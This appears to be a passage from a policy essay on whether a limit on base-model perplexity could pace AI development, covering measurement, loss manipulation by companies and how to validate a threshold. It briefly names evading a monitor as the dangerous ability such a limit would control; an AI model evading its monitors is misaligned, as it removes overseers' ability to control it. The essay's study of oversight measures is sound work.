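A developer choosing between two base models only needs to know which is better, and perplexity may often rank them correctly. A limit on perplexity instead uses it as what Koyejo calls a certificate. The limit separates models a company may build from those it may not, so the cutoff has to correspond to a real difference between the models on either side.

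So far people have found these correspondences only in hindsight. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. It also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in log-perplexity. A prediction in 2023 that models at about 0.9 would stay roughly as capable as GPT-4 would have been badly wrong.

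A fixed limit would also become weaker over time. If reinforcement learning keeps improving, a base model with a log-perplexity of 0.71 can be trained into a more capable system in 2028 than in 2026. The limit would have to change as training methods improved, and the size of the change couldn't be determined from perplexity.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026), an essay on limiting computing power instead, lists requirements for any definition of capabilities activities. Restricting the activity should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust their work to avoid the restriction, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Perplexity could meet the last requirement well if an outside tester measured it on a shared text. It does worse on the others, because companies could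 disguise a base model's loss or put more effort into reinforcement learning.

### What would justify a limit at 0.70

Suppose developers agreed not to train models below a loss of 0.70 until they had a better way to monitor them. They would first need a common measurement. An outside evaluator could keep several private texts, including code, mathematics and ordinary prose, and report the loss per character on each. If the models ranked very differently on different texts, the developers would have no single value to limit.

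They would also need to know what can be built from a base model just above the limit. Researchers could take base models with losses of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72, give each the strongest reinforcement learning and software available, and measure the ability the limit is meant to control, such as evading a monitor. The strongest result matters more than the average, because a single company could reproduce it. If the dangerous ability appeared at about the same loss in models from different companies, and more reinforcement learning didn't produce it at higher losses, there would be a good case for a limit just above that value. If enough reinforcement learning produced the ability at every loss, no limit on pretraining could prevent it. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 are a reason to fear the second outcome, though those gains were in general capability, not in evading monitors.

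Predictions would be stronger evidence than explanations after the fact. Before anyone tests a model at 0.70, researchers could write down what they expect it to do and what result would count as a failed prediction. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a prediction about timing, but "transformative capabilities" is too vague to check. A separate team should also try to raise a model's measured loss without making the model less capable. If the team could add 0.05, a limit intended to apply at 0.70 would have to be set at 0.75, or auditors would need enough access to detect the manipulation.

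Companies could adopt a limit sooner if crossing it triggered more tests instead of a halt. A false alarm would then waste some time and money, so the exact limit would need less justification. Ajeya Cotra of METR, also quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers perplexity a natural metric for many possible ways of pacing development. But a company would still have to test models that hadn't reached the limit, or it would miss the next system that improves as o3 did, with almost no change in loss.
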